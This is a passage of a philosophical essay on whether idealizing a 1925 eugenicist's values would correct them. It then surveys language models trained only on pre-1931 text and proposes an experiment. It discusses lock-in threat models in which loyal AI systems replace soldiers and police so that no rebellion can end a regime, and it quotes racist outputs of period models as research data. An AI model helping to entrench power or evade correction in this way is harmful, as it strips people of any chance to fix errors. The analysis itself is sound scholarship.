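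Yudkowsky's reasons for counting all living humans would also have been less persuasive in the 1920s. On Arbital, he defends counting only living humans partly because this includes everyone in the current political process, while the animals and dead people left out cannot protest. The political process of 1925 excluded most of humanity, so the same reasoning could have supported counting far fewer people. He does include powerless people such as uncontacted tribes, mainly because he thinks ignoring their wishes would be unfair, but many designers in 1925 would have disputed that judgment.

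Counting people's preferences in order to prevent a fight protects only those who are able to fight. Japan got a hearing at the 1919 peace conference in Paris because it was a great power. William Monroe Trotter, a Black newspaper editor from Boston, wanted to raise the treatment of Black Americans there. The State Department refused him a passport, so he took a job as a ship's cook to get to France, but Wilson did not meet with him there.

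The al-Qaeda test is more promising, because it could persuade even a racist. Suppose Plecker had to advise a Japanese or Black programmer who might finish first. He couldn't expect this rival to favor white people, so he would have a good reason to recommend counting everyone equally. But he would have to believe that such a rival could finish first, and a man who thought other races inferior might not.

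The test is even harder to apply to people in institutions, whom nobody in 1925 imagined as programmers. Yudkowsky is unsure how to idealize infants or people with brain damage. If the AI extrapolated each of them separately, they might never want what most people would call a rescue, so he leaves the matter to the extrapolated majority. The majority of 1925 might have put inmates in the same category, and then a woman diagnosed as feeble-minded could have lost her say in the result as well as her ability to have children. Yudkowsky also admits that an extrapolated majority of 80 percent could vote to disenfranchise the other 20 percent, and he refuses to rule this out in advance.

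A designer in 1925 could reply that the starting population hardly matters. If the idealized physician would want everyone to count equally, an AI that started with doctors and professors would learn this from them and include everyone else. Arbital uses this reply to justify leaving out animals, and acknowledges that it would equally justify starting with only the people who build the AI. The reply works if idealization makes the physician willing to let others count equally. If it doesn't, an AI that starts with everyone alive can still abolish his racial laws, but only because other people outvote him.

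## Whether idealized values inherit the values they start from

Whether the idealized physician would let other people count equally depends on how much of his present outlook the process preserves. Critics of idealization suspect that it would preserve too much, and their argument has four steps:

1. What someone wants after idealization depends on his starting values, the facts he learns and the rules for revising his values.
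2. Facts alone do not determine what anyone should want for its own sake.
3. The people who choose the rules hold the starting values themselves, or values much like them.
4. A basic moral error in the starting values can therefore survive.

The second step goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone. Even if the physician learned everything sterilization does to an inmate and how much it saves taxpayers, he would still need a value to judge whether the saving justifies the operation.

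The argument's conclusion is only that an error can survive idealization. How much this matters depends on how far the idealized values change when the starting values change. Suppose a second physician shares all the first one's views, except that he thinks no public benefit can justify operating on someone who refuses. An AI gives both men the same facts and idealizes their values by the same rules. If inheritance is full, they still disagree about this, and idealization changes only their opinions on how to get what they want. If it is partial, they come to agree on some questions but not others. If there is no inheritance, they end up with the same values.

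An idealization procedure could lead everyone to the same mistake, so agreement wouldn't show that the result was good. If idealized values kept everything they started from, good values would survive too, such as the second physician's respect for a refusal. Partial inheritance looks most likely, which makes the dispute about which values survive. Many geneticists kept their eugenic aims after their theory of feeble-mindedness failed, which suggests that some values persist, but hundreds of starting points led to about twenty equilibria in Freivogel's simulations, which suggests that others don't.

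### Coherent people with terrible values

Philosophers have imagined several people who would keep their terrible values however well informed and logical they became. One is Hare's fanatic, a Nazi who would accept his own death if he turned out to be Jewish. He makes no factual mistakes and applies his principle impartially, but he cares more about an ideal than about anyone's interests, including his own.

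The Nazi loses his life if he is consistent, but the physician would lose almost nothing by being consistent about sterilization. He is about fifty, and he could sincerely say that if he had been feeble-minded, he would have wanted the state to sterilize him.

In *Moral Thinking* (1981), Hare tried to show that even a fanatic would usually abandon his ideal. He argued that you cannot fully understand another person's suffering without acquiring an equally strong wish not to suffer like that if you were in their place. A fanatic who understood all his victims would have to weigh their wishes against his ideal, and they would almost always outweigh it. This might save the inmates, but only because Hare has in effect built equal weighting into his definition of understanding. A skilled torturer seems to understand pain quite well without wanting it to stop.

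The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants only to make other people suffer, is perfectly consistent, and never reasons badly. Gibbard (2007) raised the general problem behind such cases: if moral reasoning connects intuitions to one another, why should anyone trust the intuitions it starts from?

Sharon Street, another American philosopher, accepts that people like this Caligula make no mistake by their own standards. Her 2009 article *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* takes its title from a case that Derek Parfit invented. A man cares about pain in the normal way, except that he never minds the prospect of pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, reads the case in two ways. If the man's preferences change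 at midnight, his earlier and later selves are in conflict, and he wakes up on Tuesday regretting the painful operation he has scheduled. If he is indifferent to Tuesday's pain even while he feels it, he has nothing to regret, and though he is very strange, it is hard to say what he has got wrong.

Street concludes from such cases that no "substantive moral conclusions" (her words, as quoted by Walden) follow merely from the standpoint of someone who makes judgments about reasons. She thinks what someone has reason to do depends on the particular values he happens to have.

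These examples show that consistency and information do not guarantee decency, but they are much weaker evidence about what idealization would do to real eugenicists. Caligula keeps his aim because he has no other aims for it to conflict with, whereas the physician also cares about his patients, his country and his reputation for fairness. Idealizing the physician's values requires working out which of his aims he would give up where they conflict.

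### Many ways to idealize one man

That decision depends on the rules. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, compares people with Clippy, an imaginary robot that maximizes paperclips. Engineers wrote Clippy's goal in one place in its program, so they could make the robot much smarter without changing the goal. People have no separate goal of this kind, because their beliefs, habits and desires are tangled together, and idealization is meant to turn them into a coherent set of values. An instruction to idealize the physician without changing his values therefore has no clear meaning.

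Carlsmith imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel, which contains no falsehoods or errors of logic, regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to him. The book looks like brainwashing to him now, but after reading it he would call it an insight. An AI idealizing the physician's values in 1925 would also have had to choose between books. Du Bois's *The Souls of Black Folk* might have moved him towards equality, while Thomas Dixon's *The Clansman*, a popular novel that glorified the Ku Klux Klan, might have moved him the other way. Full information would expose Dixon's false history, but novels also shape readers' sympathies, and no fact determines which sympathies a person ought to have.

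One of the three ways Carlsmith considers for choosing the rules is to find a procedure that anyone should accept, whatever their values. Full information is the best candidate, but it leaves most of a person's internal conflicts unresolved. Designers therefore add requirements such as empathy, calm or freedom from bias, and adding each one is a value judgment. Carlsmith asks, for example, why we should consult someone in "a cool hour, instead of a hot one".

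The physician could also choose the rules himself. But he admires scientific detachment and considers pity a weakness in an administrator, so he might ask the AI to make him less sensitive to an inmate's pleas. He would then be judging all his other values by his opinions about the procedure, and those opinions would go unchecked.

The remaining option is to use whatever procedure the idealized physician would endorse. This is circular, and Carlsmith objects that "self-ratification is too cheap", since almost any procedure could pass. A physician brainwashed into caring only about racial purity would probably be grateful for the brainwashing.

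He still thinks a person's many possible idealized selves might agree on a good deal. Few of his own would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible, and he might reasonably defer to what most of them wanted. If nine in ten idealized versions of a physician opposed forced sterilization, that would be encouraging. But all ten would have started with the same upbringing and profession, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among ten different people. Support for sterilization is also more likely to survive idealization than a desire to eat bricks, because the physician starts out with reasons for supporting sterilization.

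Carlsmith's problems support the third step of the argument from starting values, but less strongly than they may seem to. People can choose a rule without knowing that it will undermine their own views. Brigham accepted ordinary standards of evidence, which eventually led him to withdraw his own book. In 1925 both Du Bois and Plecker would presumably have said that people should know the facts and avoid contradicting themselves. A rule that both sides accept is less likely to favour either side's errors. But opponents would agree on only a few such rules, too few to complete the idealization.

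### The ideals that prejudiced people already held

The argument also treats starting values as a source of error, although they can help correct it. Gunnar Myrdal's account of the American Creed explains how. He distinguished general values, such as liberty and fair opportunity, from specific ones, such as a man's wish to keep Black families off his street. People held both but recognized the general values as morally higher. They proclaimed these in public and tended to make excuses for the specific ones.

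Myrdal also thought that white southerners cared most about preventing intermarriage, then about maintaining social etiquette and segregated facilities, and less about keeping discrimination in voting, the courts and jobs. He found that Black southerners ranked these issues in roughly the opposite order. White people could therefore have granted much of what Black people most wanted without giving up what they themselves valued most. With reflection, a physician might fairly quickly have come to support fair courts and open hiring, while still being horrified by a mixed marriage.

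An experiment from the late 1960s supports Myrdal's mechanism. Milton Rokeach, a social psychologist at Michigan State University, asked students to rank a list of values. He then showed some of them that students typically ranked freedom far above equality, and suggested that this meant they cared more about their own freedom than about other people's. Several months later, the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sent everyone in the study an invitation to join. More than twice as many students responded from the group that had seen the comparison as from the group that had not. But these students lived in a time and place where equality was already respectable, and Rokeach had told them which of the two values looked selfish. A eugenicist in 1925 could have used the same technique to tell the physician that he put private pity above his duty to the nation.

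Rob Bensinger, who writes about AI risk, defended idealization more boldly in an online discussion. If the coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) of nineteenth-century slave owners would still be racist, he argued, then either the facts justify racism or slave owners had radically different basic norms of reasoning from ours, such as caring nothing for consistency or giving no weight to empathy. He also thought slavery's defenders had disappeared too quickly for their values to have been very deep.

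Bensinger leaves out a third possibility, that slave owners had the same norms as modern people but weighed them differently. A person can give empathy some weight and still give more to pride, fear or loyalty to their own group. The speed of the change is also poor evidence. White Americans took more than a century after abolition to accept interracial marriage, and much of that change came from new generations replacing old ones.

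Two slave owners from Virginia illustrate both sides of the dispute. Robert Carter III, one of the richest planters in the state, began freeing about 500 people in 1791, partly because of his religious beliefs. His contemporary Thomas Jefferson, who had written that all men are created equal, condemned slavery but freed only a handful of the roughly 600 people he owned during his life. He also speculated that Black people were naturally inferior, a belief that Myrdal later described as an escape from the creed. Idealization could probably have helped Jefferson, since he already thought slavery was wrong but lacked better facts and a stronger will. It would be less likely to help the physician, who thinks that sterilization is right.

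The creed also gives inmates less protection than it gives racial minorities. Many Americans who believed in equal liberty assumed that it applied only to people who could govern themselves, which excluded children and people they considered incompetent. The physician could extend the creed to every race and still make that exception. Full information might even weaken his belief in the creed, if he believes in equal rights only because he falsely believes a Creator endowed people with them.

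This complicates the reply that the values of the 1920s rested on false beliefs and that people would have given them up once those beliefs were corrected. Some values clearly did rest on false beliefs, but people can also use a false belief to defend a value that doesn't depend on it. A value depends on a belief if the person would give up the value after losing the belief and finding no substitute for it. The physician might give up his contempt for "lower" races in that situation, but he would probably keep his view that the public good outranks bodily liberty, since he can support it with true examples such as quarantine.

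### Whether reason leads everyone to the same values

A more ambitious reply is that starting values don't matter, because fully rational people would agree. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay on whether intelligence and goals can vary independently, supports this with Parfit's case of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on future Tuesdays. If he were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad pain is, and he would start caring about pain on Tuesdays too. By the same reasoning, a fully rational physician would see that pain is equally bad in a Sicilian and a Dane.

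The comparison is persuasive against simple contempt but less so against partiality, because most people think it is reasonable to care more about their own children than about strangers, and the physician regards his nation as a sort of extended family. The comparison also doesn't settle how he should weigh an inmate's pain against a benefit to the public. He can admit that her suffering is exactly as bad as anyone else's and still think the benefit justifies it.

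In *The Moral Problem*, Michael Smith bases his case for convergence partly on history. He points out that people once disagreed just as stubbornly about slavery, workers' rights and women's rights, and that moral argument helped end those disagreements. He does not claim to have proved that all fully rational people would agree, and he accepts that if they wouldn't, there would be no moral facts of the kind he describes. His examples show that argument can change deeply held views, though the people who eventually agreed had also lived through wars, elections and the deaths of many opponents.

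Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher influenced by Kant, tries to derive a shared morality from the act of choosing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), she argues roughly that people can step back from their desires and ask whether those desires give them good reasons to act. In her view, when people decide that an end is worth pursuing, they confer value on it, so they must regard their own capacity for rational choice as valuable. Since other people have the same capacity, she concludes, it would be incoherent to value it only in oneself.

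Korsgaard allows that more particular identities, such as being a parent, a citizen or a doctor, also create obligations, but only if they are compatible with valuing humanity in everyone. In her view, a member of the Mafia may be loyal and brave, but he fails as a rational agent because he cannot justify what he does on principles that everyone could share. She would presumably say the same of the physician if he sees himself as a guardian of the national stock.

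Korsgaard's critics object that something can make value possible without having value itself. Nobody could value anything without oxygen, for example, but it doesn't follow that oxygen deserves unconditional respect. Others suspect that she assumes from the start that humanity is valuable, instead of deriving this from the nature of choice.

Even if Korsgaard's argument succeeds, it may not protect some of the inmates the physician wants to sterilize. She argues that everyone must value humanity, by which she means the capacity for rationality. This would rule out racial hierarchy once the physician accepted that people of every race have this capacity. But he supports sterilizing inmates because he thinks they cannot reason well. He was wrong about Carrie Buck, but some inmates did have severe intellectual disabilities, and Korsgaard would need a further argument to protect them.

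Arbital rejects the idea that a valid moral argument must persuade every rational mind. A machine whose only goal is to make paperclips could understand the argument perfectly and go on making them. This is a sound objection to convergence among all possible minds, but people are far more like one another than like such a machine. Almost everywhere, they love their children, dislike pain and resent humiliation. Smith could be wrong about rational agents in general and nearly right about human beings, though the disputes over sterilization suggest that human agreement might not extend to how the people in Virginia's institutions should be treated.

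### Whether moral change comes from reflection

The replies so far assume that reflection can improve people's moral views. Phil Goetz, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, disputes this in *Value evolution*. He argues that societies adopt moral reforms when the reforms suit the people in power. He says the northern United States turned against slavery partly because its short growing season made hiring workers cheaper than keeping slaves all year. If history works like this, nobody reasoned their way from the values of 1925 to those of today, and it would be unwise to expect an idealized physician to do so.

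Commenters on the essay found serious problems with the example. Factories can use workers all year, so cold winters don't explain why northern industry managed without slaves. Machines did not take over cotton picking until the mid-twentieth century. Most of the tropical colonies in the Americas abolished slavery before the United States did, and much of the organized opposition to slavery in the English-speaking world came from Quakers and evangelicals. One commenter suggested that a single costly moral reform would refute the theory. Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is a good candidate. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated in 1999 that it cost nearly 2 percent of national income a year for sixty years.

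A weaker version of Goetz's claim is more plausible. Interests may affect which moral arguments succeed, even if they don't produce the arguments. Du Bois made a strong case against segregation in the 1920s. In 1952 the US Justice Department urged the Supreme Court to reject segregated schools, partly because racial discrimination damaged the country's reputation abroad during the Cold War. An AI could have presented Du Bois's case to the physician before the Cold War, but we can't tell from the history whether he would have found it convincing without that additional motive.

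Goetz also doubts that moral progress makes people more consistent. He thinks the warrior virtues of the *Iliad* fit together quite well, and that Christianity made Western ethics much less coherent by telling people to love their enemies. This history is very rough, but if the best part of someone's morality is an ideal that clashes with everything else he believes, an idealization procedure that favors coherence may remove it. The physician, for example, could lose his occasional pity for an inmate because it conflicts with his other views.

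One commenter answered that CEV adjusts the values people have now only in ways they would approve of, and does not try to predict how culture will develop. This description is fair, so messy historical change is no direct evidence against CEV. But it also means that CEV depends more on what people like the physician would approve of.

### Judging the 1920s by present values

Calling the physician's views errors assumes that present values, which also have a history, are better. Goetz argues that no evidence could support this assumption, because a society that thought other values were superior would already have adopted them. On this view, people will always see the past as progress towards their own values.

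That last part is historically doubtful. Ancient Greeks told of a decline from a golden age, and Hindu tradition describes a similar decline through four ages. Still, people who complained of decline may have meant that their ancestors lived up to the same standards better, not that they had better standards.

Another commenter proposed a test based on how people would react to visiting another era. A modern visitor to ancient Rome would be horrified by slavery, while a Roman visiting the present would mainly be surprised that anyone could manage without it. If so, the Roman accepted slavery as a necessity rather than valuing it for itself. Someone else replied that many visitors from the past would be disgusted to see people of different races marrying. Both points could apply to the physician, who would probably be delighted that doctors can now prevent some intellectual disabilities with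 a diet, but appalled that nearly all Americans approve of interracial marriage. The test suggests that he would accept much of the modern verdict on sterilization, but on race it shows only how much he disagrees.

Learning where a value came from can also weaken confidence in it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, illustrate this with a person who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that somebody gave him a pill to make him believe this. The discovery does not prove the belief false, but he no longer has a good reason to hold it. Some philosophers argue that evolution acted like the pill, because it favoured values that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those values were true.

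The physician disapproves of mixed marriages partly because he grew up in a segregated country, and a modern reader may approve of them partly because she grew up after the defeat of Nazi Germany. If the origin of his view counts against it, she needs a reason to trust hers. One possible reason is that her view developed while more of the people affected could speak, vote and do research. The debate of the 1920s mostly excluded the people whose marriages and bodies it concerned, so it lacked evidence they could have provided. This does not prove that present values are correct, and it assumes that the testimony of those people matters. However, the physician already treats testimony as evidence when he listens to patients before diagnosing them.

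Philosophers disagree about what counts as a moral error. Moral realists believe that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks. For them, sterilizing Carrie Buck was wrong even if every idealized person in 1925 would have approved, and an AI that acted on that approval would have made a mistake. Realists might therefore prefer an AI that looks for the true moral theory, one of the targets that Dale and Saad discuss. But in 1925 such an AI would have had to start from somebody's moral judgments, because no instrument detects wrongness, and realists have no sure way to prevent it from inheriting the errors in those judgments.

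Constructivists believe that moral truths depend on what people would accept under suitable conditions. Korsgaard, a constructivist, thinks these conditions lead everyone to the same basic morality, so she can call the physician mistaken by his own standards as a rational being. Street, another constructivist, thinks a person's reasons depend on his particular values. On her view, if the fully idealized physician still favoured sterilization, he would have made no mistake that he could discover, but she could still condemn and resist him based on her own values. Dale and Saad compare this kind of view to etiquette, where a different history would have produced different rules, and those rules would not have been false.

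Maclure defends a version of Street's approach that gives more weight to how people's dealings with one another over time have shaped morality. This version makes it easier to criticize the physician from within his own period, since Black Americans were already demanding equality and he had not answered them. It is less useful in the case of inmates, because they had few ways to make their claims heard.

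Arbital offers a different way to keep morality from changing with the person. In its account, the way a person's mind works now fixes what "right" means for that person. A pill that made you want to commit murder would change your wishes without making murder right. A modern reader can therefore say that forced sterilization would have been wrong even if she had grown up in the 1880s and approved of it. But the physician's mind fixes what "right" means for him in the same way. If his extrapolated values differed from hers, they would mean different things by "right," and an AI built to serve him would follow his values.

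### When a result becomes permanent

People in 1925 did not need to settle this dispute to see that they might be wrong. The safest response is to make sure someone can correct the result later. Past societies usually had a chance to make corrections, whether they wanted it or not, because no regime lasted forever. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) list four things that have ended regimes or changed their values, and argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, could remove all four. The third column of the table applies their list to the errors of the 1920s.

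| Source of change | Example from the past | Eugenics and racial hierarchy | How AGI could remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Foreign intervention** | Spain and its local allies conquered the Aztec empire. | Allied armies ended Nazi rule in Germany after twelve years. | A world government with loyal AI systems would have no foreign rivals. |
| **Ageing and death** | New leaders changed the course of the Soviet Union and China. | Younger, more tolerant Americans replaced older ones. | AI systems need not age, and better medicine might stop people from ageing. |
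| **New technology** | The printing press helped Protestantism to spread. | Television brought attacks on civil rights marchers into white homes. | A dominant group could control new technology before it helped anyone else. |
| **Rebellion** | Soldiers and police have joined coups or refused to stop them. | Civil rights protesters defied segregation laws. | Loyal AI systems could replace the soldiers and police. |

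These sources of change may not be equally important. Finnveden and colleagues cite an unpublished analysis that found that ending ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only about four more years. They also argue that such stability is possible, but they don't predict that anyone will choose it.

An institution would need to preserve its values as well as its power. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing the values in whole minds, either detailed copies of human brains or AI systems that have studied what the founders wanted. The institution would keep many copies in different places and use error-correcting codes to repair damaged data. When a new situation arose, it could start a fresh copy of the original mind, explain what had happened and ask for a ruling. Several copies could vote, in case one had changed its mind by accident. A very cautious institution might prevent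 its AI systems from studying philosophy that could alter their values. Finnveden and colleagues think such an institution could last for at least millions of years if it had support from most of the world's economic and military powers.

If Virginia had had this technology in 1925, it could have kept a copy of the physician. A board in 2025 could wake the copy and ask about genetic tests he had never heard of, and he would answer with the values of 1925 because he had not lived through the century since. Idealizing the physician before copying him would improve his answers, but any basic error that remained would last as long as the institution did.

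If people can run the procedure again, they have further chances to find an error that the first run missed. This helps only if they correct the error before someone makes the result permanent. Suppose that each year there is a small chance *c* that a new run corrects the error and a small chance *l* that the result becomes permanent. The chance of correcting the error in time is then about *c*/(*c* + *l*). If *c* is 2 percent and *l* is 1 percent, that chance is about two in three. Halving *l* raises it to about four in five.

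The calculation assumes that later runs are as likely to find the error as earlier ones, and they may not be. If the first result determines what schools teach and newspapers print, the second run will start with people who grew up under it. They might approve of it for the same reason that Carlsmith's brainwashed man approves of his brainwashing. A useful second run would need people who had been free to disagree with the first result.

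Rerunning a procedure can also make things worse. A German AI that rejected racial hierarchy in 1925 might have accepted it in 1935, after two years of Nazi propaganda. Finnveden and colleagues recognize that some stability may be good for this reason, for example to protect basic human rights. They suggest an institution open to change only from a few sources its founders endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. In Virginia in 1925, though, the electorate excluded most Black citizens, and moral reflection might have meant a committee of doctors. The founders would have had to let people they did not trust reopen the question.

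They would also have had to restrain the AI between runs. A quota or a marriage law could be repealed after a later run, although the people affected would not get back the years they had lost. A sterilization could not be undone with the surgery of the time. Virginia sterilized Carrie Buck in October 1927, five months after the Supreme Court's decision, so a correction in 1928 would have come too late for her. An AI that took its own fallibility seriously would therefore have refused to sterilize anyone against their will, even when its best estimate was that the physician's idealized wishes favored doing so.

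## What language models trained only on old text can show

A historically bounded model is a language model, the kind of system behind modern chatbots, trained only on text written before a chosen date. Researchers can now question a model trained on little besides what a physician of 1925 could have read, though they cannot give the physician himself better facts or another century to think. Such models reproduce many of the moral judgments of their period, so they could serve as a starting point for idealization.

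A modern chatbot playing a eugenicist is a poor substitute for a model trained only on old text, because it was also trained on later accounts of eugenics. Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that no prompt can fully remove this hindsight. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) found that showing a modern model examples of period prose did not make it write in period style. Further training on such prose produced imitations that fooled an automated judge but not human readers. If a modern model playing a eugenicist changed its mind about sterilization, it might only be repeating later views from its training data.

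### Building talkie

Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released talkie, one of the largest historically bounded models, in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It learned to predict the next word or part of a word from 260 billion of these units of English text, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The text stops at the end of 1930 because American copyright has expired on works up to that date. Talkie's training data also includes a great deal of older writing, since 1930 is only the cutoff (Digital Humanities Now, *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?*, 2026).

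All of this text came from paper, and scanning errors make models learn more slowly. In controlled tests, models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to about 70 percent. Newer scanning software makes fewer errors but sometimes inserts modern facts.

A model that only continues text is hard to talk to, so Levine and colleagues trained talkie further for conversation. They first used questions and answers built from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. Then Claude, a modern AI model made by Anthropic, graded talkie's replies for how well they followed instructions, and they trained talkie to write more like the replies with high grades. Finally, they trained it on conversations between talkie and another version of Claude.

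Later knowledge can enter at each stage. A library may have misdated a book, or a modern editor may have added an introduction or footnotes. Levine and colleagues filtered out documents with anachronistic wording, and talkie is worse at predicting descriptions of events after 1930. But it can still produce some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. This is a problem for questions about race, because the war changed what scientists were willing to publish on the subject. Claude's grades made an earlier version of talkie answer in lists like a modern chatbot, and they could also have passed on modern moral views, which would be harder to notice.

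TypewriterLM has an earlier cutoff and stricter tuning. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained its 7.24 billion parameters on 54 billion pieces of text from 1700 to 1913. In its conversational training, each answer could use only words from a particular old passage and a short list of common words such as "the". Luo and colleagues asked several historical models about events before and after each model's cutoff. The conversational version of talkie gave some correct information about 0.9 percent of the later events, and the conversational versions of TypewriterLM did so for about 0.3 to 0.6 percent. One fact that leaked into TypewriterLM was the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which came from a late volume of a series that the library had catalogued under the series' starting date. Such a fact is easy to recognize, but Luo and colleagues warn that later social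 values may leak too, and that their test would not catch them.

Models trained only on old text are better at recognizing answers that fit their period than at writing them. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930. When the models had to fill a gap in a passage by rating possible answers, talkie, which was trained on old text, chose correctly 39.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.2 percent for its "modern twin", which has the same design but was trained on web pages. But talkie could not compete with commercial models when it had to write its own answers.

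### The moral judgments in old text

In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues collected moral judgments from talkie and GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. They turned old survey questions into unfinished sentences, such as one about a married woman taking a paid job, and had each model complete them with a judgment and a reason. They repeated each question 25 times and generally used an answer from the majority side. The models gave opposite judgments on ten of the twelve questions. For example, talkie's output described marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

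Eight of the questions came from early Gallup polls, and talkie's answers matched the majority of the public on five of them. This is a weak check because the polls date from 1936 to 1969. None of the twelve questions was about sterilization, so the results do not show whether talkie's answers would support the physician's main policy.

Yakura and colleagues randomly assigned 240 adults in Britain and the United States to talk with one of the two models and predict its verdicts. Before and after, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much people today and people a century ago valued being kind, honest, nice and good. At first, both groups thought morality had declined. This perceived decline shrank by 0.87 points among those who talked with talkie and by 0.08 among those who talked with GPT-5.5. Almost all of the change came from participants giving people a century ago lower ratings.

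The experiment shows that talkie can change how people see the 1920s, at least for a few minutes. It did not test whether talkie's judgments improve with reflection. Some participants came close to testing this when they pointed out that talkie endorsed equality in general but not for particular groups, the same conflict Myrdal found in white Americans. Yakura and colleagues do not report how talkie responded.

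Models in other languages have also absorbed the prejudices of their sources. For *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained small models on Polish text published from 1800 to 1918. Given the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", one model described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for local office. A larger one imitated a statistical report and invented figures about foreign Jews. Prejudice was less common with neutral prompts. About 12 percent of the larger model's replies to these mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group, and Kocur judged 3 of the 32 such replies he read to be prejudiced. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) reports that a model of classical Chinese reproduces its sources' views on gender, ethnicity and social rank.

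### Two attempts to train for moral improvement

ProgressGym, which Tianyi Qiu and colleagues released in 2024, was an early attempt to learn from history how moral views change. It includes versions of Llama 3 adapted to text from each of nine centuries, and it tests how well other algorithms follow changes in values from one century to the next or predict the next change. One approach is to measure how values shifted in the past and project the shift forward. Because Llama 3 is a modern model, even the medieval versions had already been trained on text from later centuries.

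Projecting the trend would have failed badly on eugenics. Educated opinion moved towards it between 1883 and 1925, so an AI that extended the trend would have recommended more sterilization. That would have been a correct forecast, since sterilizations peaked in the 1930s and 1940s. A longer trend that included the abolition of slavery might have pointed towards greater respect for individuals, but someone would have had to choose to follow the longer trend.

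Another approach is to reward good moral reasoning and hope that better judgments follow. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet tried this in October 2026 with a small version of Google's Gemma 4. They took 156 dilemmas from classic literature and used a logic program to confirm that nobody could fulfil both conflicting duties. The model wrote eight arguments about each dilemma from a given ethical standpoint, compared them in pairs, and learned to write more like the winners.

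| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the two options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and used "must" and "should" more often, but its judgment did not improve. A physician who practised defending his views might change in the same way. The study is only indirect evidence about reflective equilibrium, because giving the same answer when the options swap places is a much weaker kind of consistency than reflective equilibrium, and the model itself judged which arguments were good.

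### An experiment on idealization

Nobody seems to have published a study that gives a historically bounded model corrected facts, counterarguments or time to reflect on eugenics or race. Such a study would not be very difficult now that talkie and its twin are available.

The study would begin by asking talkie three kinds of question. The factual questions would include whether most feeble-minded children have feeble-minded parents. The policy questions would include whether the state may sterilize an inmate who refuses. The conditional questions would include whether the state could do so if heredity were certain and the board never made a mistake, and perhaps whether the law should treat two races equally if one were more intelligent on average. Researchers would put each question in several wordings and collect many answers. If talkie opposed forced sterilization from the start, there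 would be no error about sterilization to correct, and the study would have to concentrate on race.

Each new conversation would then include one of the following.

| Condition | What talkie receives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts of 1925** | Punnett's calculation, Brigham's scores by years of residence, Carrie Buck's school record | Full information as Brandt defined it |
| **Later facts** | The Birmingham school records, modern genetics, how sterilized women felt afterwards | "Knew more" in coherent extrapolated volition |
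| **Contradictions** | Its own conflicting verdicts, with a request to make them agree | Narrow reflective equilibrium |
| **Counterarguments** | Darrow on eugenics, Du Bois on race | Wide reflective equilibrium |
| **Time** | Repeated requests to think further, with no new information | Longer thought |
| **Neutral text** | The same amount of text about bridges | Whether answers drift anyway |
| **False facts** | Invented evidence for some other harmful policy | Whether talkie goes along with anything |

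The factual texts should use period vocabulary and avoid evaluative words, as Brandt required. The counterarguments would probably be less new to talkie than to the physician, because Darrow and Du Bois published before the cutoff and their writing may be in its training data.

The modern twin would show whether a model of this size can follow Punnett's calculation. Repeating the study with TypewriterLM would help detect leaks, since its answers depend less on modern models. People should score the replies without knowing which text talkie had received. When Kocur tried five modern language models as judges of prejudice, the highest rate any of them reported was 6.3 times the lowest.

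Suppose 80 percent of talkie's answers favour forced sterilization at first, 75 percent after the neutral text and 50 percent after the later facts. The later facts then account for a drop of 25 points. But if false claims about tuberculosis just as readily produced answers in favour of sterilizing tuberculosis patients, which the Bristol doctors of 1929 were willing to do, the drop would show only that talkie's answers follow whatever text it has just been given.

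If talkie passed that test, the conditional questions would show what had changed. Support in its answers might fall for the actual policy but not for sterilization by a board that never made mistakes, in which case the facts would have removed the policy's justification but left the value behind it. If support fell on both questions, the information about the inmates would have changed the value too, as defenders of full information hope. Talkie might also accept the new facts and still support the policy, which would suggest that the policy had never depended much on the old claims. If it failed the factual questions even after reading the answers, it would be too weak a model for the experiment.

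A second stage could measure dependence on starting values directly. Yakura and colleagues suggest continuing a model's training on the writings of one person or community. Researchers could train one copy of talkie further on medical and eugenics journals and another on Black and Catholic newspapers, then give both the same treatment:

*inheritance* = (difference between the copies afterwards) / (difference between them before)

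If 90 percent of the medical copy's answers favoured sterilization at first, and 30 percent of the other copy's did, the difference would be 60 points. If those figures then fell to 50 and 20 percent, the difference would be 30 points, half the original, and inheritance would be 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that the whole difference remained, and 0 that none did. The direction of change would also have to be reported, because two copies that both ended at 90 percent in favour would score 0 too.

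### What a model's change of mind would be worth

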